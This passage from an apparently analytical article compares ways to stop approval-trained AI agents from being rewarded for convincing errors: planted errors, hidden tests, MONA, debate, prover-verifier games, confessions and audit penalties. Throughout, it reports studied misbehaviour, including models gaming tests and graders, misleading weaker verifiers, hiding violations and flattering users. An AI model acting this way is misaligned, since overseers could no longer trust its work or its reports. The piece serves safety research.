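Staged review is also vulnerable to convincing errors, because they help a proposer reach the next stage. Suppose that two agents are each wrong 5% of the time, and that reviewers notice 80% of the first agent's errors and 10% of the second's. The chance that reviewers notice no errors in 100 proposals is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, for the first agent and 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, for the second. A rule that relaxes review after 100 proposals without a known error is therefore much more likely to promote the agent whose mistakes are harder to see.

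The team can correct this by planting errors and making their detection part of the condition for moving on. For example, it could mix 20 realistic errors into the first stage and relax review only if the reviewers catch all of them. If they do, they probably miss fewer than 14% of such errors. If they catch only ten, finding no errors in the agent's own proposals is little reason to check those proposals less.

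## Training that rewards correctness rather than approval

Better review catches more of the convincing errors, but a vendor that trains on approvals still rewards the ones reviewers miss. The simplest step for the vendor is to keep requiring human approval before an agent's change takes effect, but to base the training reward on something else, such as tests the agent never sees or an expert's later check.

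### Keeping the gate and changing the reward

For the nightly import, the reward could come from a hidden test that includes one damaged order. The do-nothing handler would fail that test. Wen and colleagues' models also did better when trained with a reward for true correctness than with the flawed rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code against tests. Training strengthens whatever the program rewards, so the program's mistakes become part of the model's behaviour.

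Rewarding only correctness can also weaken human review. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. A coding agent trained only to pass hidden tests might similarly write correct code that nobody can review.

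The pressure for approval can also return when a company uses approval rates to choose which model to ship. Suppose a company trains two versions without using approvals. The first is correct 75% of the time, and reviewers approve 30% of its errors. The second is correct 70% of the time, and reviewers approve 60% of its errors. If reviewers approve 90% of correct work from both, the approval rates are 75% for the first and 81% for the second. If the company ships the version with the higher rate, 22% of the approved work will be wrong, compared with 10% for the other version.

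Versions can differ this much even when a company trains them in the same way. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The model had already learned to report its failures. Across the runs, the trained model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it reported ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, could move that share between 19% and 85%. If users give lower ratings when a model reports failure, a company that ships the version users like best may pick one that rarely does so. Choosing between versions using a sample of proposals that experts have checked would be safer.

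### Waiting for the consequences

When nobody can write a good test in advance, a company can delay the feedback until the results are known. Cursor partly does this by measuring whether edits persist, but many consequences arrive too late to use as feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates those consequences instead.

They argue that users who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort that prediction. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does next and what results, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the simulation. The simulated outcome depends on the facts and the user's decision, not on the chatbot's claims about them, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating.

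In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, but the shopper could not. One version of the assistant learned from immediate ratings, and the other learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model acted as the shopper in both cases. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
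|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The first assistant sometimes falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution. People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so a company that compared only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second.

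A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, which makes the outcome easy to simulate. To expose the faulty import, the simulator would have to include a damaged order and a customer who later complains about it. If it simulated only ordinary nights, the faulty fix would still earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation. Ratings based on real consequences wouldn't depend on what the simulator includes, but the company might wait months for a damaged order to cause a complaint.

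### Approving steps without rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach and remove later outcomes from the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to use an early step to make a later one easier to score. Writing *r*ᵢ for the immediate reward at step *i* and *a*ᵢ for the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, the two methods favour steps with a high value of

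ordinary training: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

The forecast still lets the agent learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first step earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they missed the hard cases. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly easy tests and then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much higher on hidden ones. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement came from not crediting the tests for the score that the code earned later.

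MONA doesn't prevent convincing errors that an agent makes in a single step. If the agent discards the exceptions in one edit and the overseer likes the edit, the agent gets the reward. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA also doesn't prevent sycophantic replies or code that stores the expected answers to known tests. Their method still trains on approval, so it can reward errors the overseer doesn't notice. It may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may not understand, and don't recommend it for today's systems.

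They also warn against feedback based on outcomes, citing RLHS as an example. In a loan-approval task, when they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, the agent went back to using the applicant's nationality, which it was supposed to ignore. This result is compatible with those of RLHS, because the shopping assistant there could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, while an agent that writes its own tests can change how its work is measured. Hindsight feedback is therefore safest where the agent has no influence over the measurement.

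### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by training two models against each other in a "prover-verifier game". The verifier, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover writes solutions and earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

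Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged its work faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and were right much more often. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, though this result comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the team acknowledges. Such a prover could supply realistic planted errors.

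The team also ran a version that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, the verifier's score went up while the share of correct solutions fell below 20%. This is direct evidence for premise 3, at least when the reviewer is a small AI model. After the verifier trained on these failures, correctness generally took longer to collapse, and with some verifiers it did not collapse during a whole training run. But the team did not find good evidence that this version made solutions easier for people to check.

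The method reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original method solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. In their own test with smaller models, a similar method solved 22.3%, compared with 57.0%. They suggest that part of the loss may be because their prover did not reason before writing its solution.

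Kim and Lee's remedy is to split the work between two models. One is trained only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check while keeping the same answer. Together, the models solved 56.9% of problems, recovering almost all the lost accuracy. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

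Both versions need a known answer to every training problem and rely on answers that are easy to compare. A translator can keep the number 42 while rewriting the argument for it, but when it rewrites a program, it has to preserve everything the program does.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 to supervise systems that know more than their judges. It is meant to help a judge recognise errors they wouldn't notice alone, by having an opponent point them out. For the nightly import, a second model could point out that the new code drops damaged orders, and the developer could then confirm this with one test.

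Recent experiments give this some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real but modest improvement, since guessing would be right half the time. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

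AI judges gained less consistently. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The study used debaters that had not been trained to debate, so it doesn't show what happens when debaters learn to win.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train the debaters. One model both solved mathematics problems and, in a separate role, criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

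| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a criticism | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, as in the earlier calculation with convincing errors. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a company without known answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

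The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, it learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Capping criticisms at 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room for complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to such exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy, but its critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

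Debate may become less reliable as the debaters become stronger relative to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that tested four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but the success rates of all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### Rewarding an honest report

Another way to expose an error is to ask the model that made it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a separate report after answering. In the report, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether its answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive more for admitting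 that it cheated.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how honesty could earn more reward than lying even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more reward on average. When the model then reports what it did, a lie may also work half the time, but showing how it cheated is easy to do and to verify. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than lying about it.

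The team tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and reports. The model learned to fool the judge about whether its answers met word-count requirements. Its reports still became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of these failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations. Later training improved the model's reports on most tests but apparently worsened them on one about deliberate underperformance.

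Most of the missed violations occurred when the model was confused or had not detected its mistake. For example, an agent that never considered damaged orders could not admit to overlooking them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

The experiments by Feng and colleagues support rewarding honesty explicitly, although they did not test confessions. Without a rule for when to use a harmless phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. With a clear rule, 19 of the 20 final models followed it perfectly. Honest reporting might become similarly stable if training specified it.

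A company could undo the separation by accident. If reviewers reject a change because of what the agent admitted in its report, and the company uses that rejection as a reward signal, training penalizes the agent for the admission. Reviewers should see the reports, but the company should not train the agent on decisions they make after reading them.

### A penalty for agreement

If a company knows which fault its reward encourages, it can subtract just enough reward to cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues derive this correction for sycophancy. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*βr*) over the base model's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and *m*₀ the average over its other answers. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

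*λ* = (1/*β*) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Among all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least.

The same formula works for any fault that a detector can identify. In the earlier example with three kinds of proposal, *β* was 4 and training raised convincing errors from 10% to 16.5% of proposals. With *m*₁ at 44.7 and *m*₀ at 25.1, the penalty is 0.14, which lowers the reward for convincing errors from 0.95 to 0.81. This holds them at 10%, and correct work rises to 87% instead of 81%.

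A company that could detect convincing errors this well would reject them, so the method is useful mainly for simpler signs of trouble, such as agreement with the user. Even then, the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers. They have not tested their own minimal penalty in a full training run. Training a model against a detector can also teach it to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour.

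### How large a penalty random audits need

A company may want to keep approval in the reward because it is cheap and plentiful. It can then have experts audit a random sample of approved proposals and penalise the errors they find. Suppose that an approved proposal earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Experts audit a share *q* of approvals and detect an error with probability *d*, in which case the agent receives −*L* instead of 1. An approved error earns on average

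(1 − *qd*) − *qdL*,

which is negative only if

*L* > (1 − *qd*) / (*qd*).

With *q* = 5% and *d* = 0.8, experts catch 4% of approved errors, so the penalty *L* must exceed 0.96/0.04 = 24. More frequent or more thorough audits allow a smaller penalty.

| Share of approvals audited | Penalty needed if audits detect 80% of errors | Penalty needed if they detect 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 49 |
| 20% | 5.25 | 11.5 |
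| 50% | 1.5 | 4 |

A penalty of 24 removes the profit from proposals that are certain to be wrong, but the agent still gains on average from any proposal that has some chance of being right. A proposal with a chance *e* of being wrong earns on average 1 − *eqd*(1 + *L*) once approved, which is 1 − *e* when *L* = 24. The penalty has to be 74 to make the agent abstain whenever the risk of error is above one third, and 249 to make it abstain whenever the risk is above 10%.

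Penalties this large can suppress useful work. Suppose a difficult repair has a 60% chance of working. It would save the company $50,000 if it worked and cost $5,000 to undo if it didn't, so it is worth $28,000 on average. An agent facing a penalty of 74 would not propose it, and might choose small, safe edits instead. The company could scale the penalty to the harm an error would do, or reduce it when the agent clearly states the risk.

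Mistaken audits make the problem worse. If auditors wrongly fail 10% of the correct proposals they check, then with *L* = 249 a correct proposal earns 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 250 = −0.25 on average, so the agent would do best to propose nothing. A 10% false alarm rate is plausible, since some benchmark tests reject working code.

The penalty has to be so large mainly because the agent is rewarded for every approved error that nobody audits. If the company rewards only audited proposals, with 1 for a pass and −*L* for a failure, the average reward for an approved error is *q*[(1 − *d*) − *dL*]. This is negative when *L* exceeds (1 − *d*)/*d*, which is only 0.25 for *d* = 0.8. But only one approval in twenty then produces a reward, so the agent needs many more proposals to learn from.

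Neither scheme works against errors that auditors also miss. Under the first scheme with *L* = 24, an approved error that audits detect only 20% of the time still earns 0.75. If audits never detect it, no penalty is large enough. Auditors should therefore use different methods from the original reviewers, and the company can estimate *d* by planting errors.

### What each method needs

| Method | Known right answers | Time | What the checker must do well |
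|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | For every training task | Little once the tests exist | Cover the cases that matter |
| Feedback after consequences | No | Little if simulated, possibly months if real | Include the harmful consequence |
| Approval of each step (MONA) | No | An overseer's judgement of every step | Recognise a bad step in advance |
| Prover-verifier games | For every training problem | Several rounds of training | Learn to verify what it can't solve |
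| Debate | No | An extra model response or two | Tell a sound objection from a false one |
| Confessions | No | One extra report | Recognise an honest admission |
| Agreement penalty | Which user beliefs are false | Little | Detect agreement reliably |
| Random audits | For the audited sample | Experts' time | Catch most errors with few false alarms |

How to reward correctness depends largely on the task. Many programming tasks have tests that can supply the reward directly, and the main work is adding the cases those tests miss. A design document or a hiring recommendation may have no right answer. For such tasks, debate and confessions are faster than waiting for consequences, but they depend on a judge who can follow the objections or verify the admissions.

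Random audits suit both kinds of work. Auditing 5% of 2,000 approvals would take 100 hours, at an hour each. The company could also use these audits, instead of the acceptance rate, to choose between versions of the agent.
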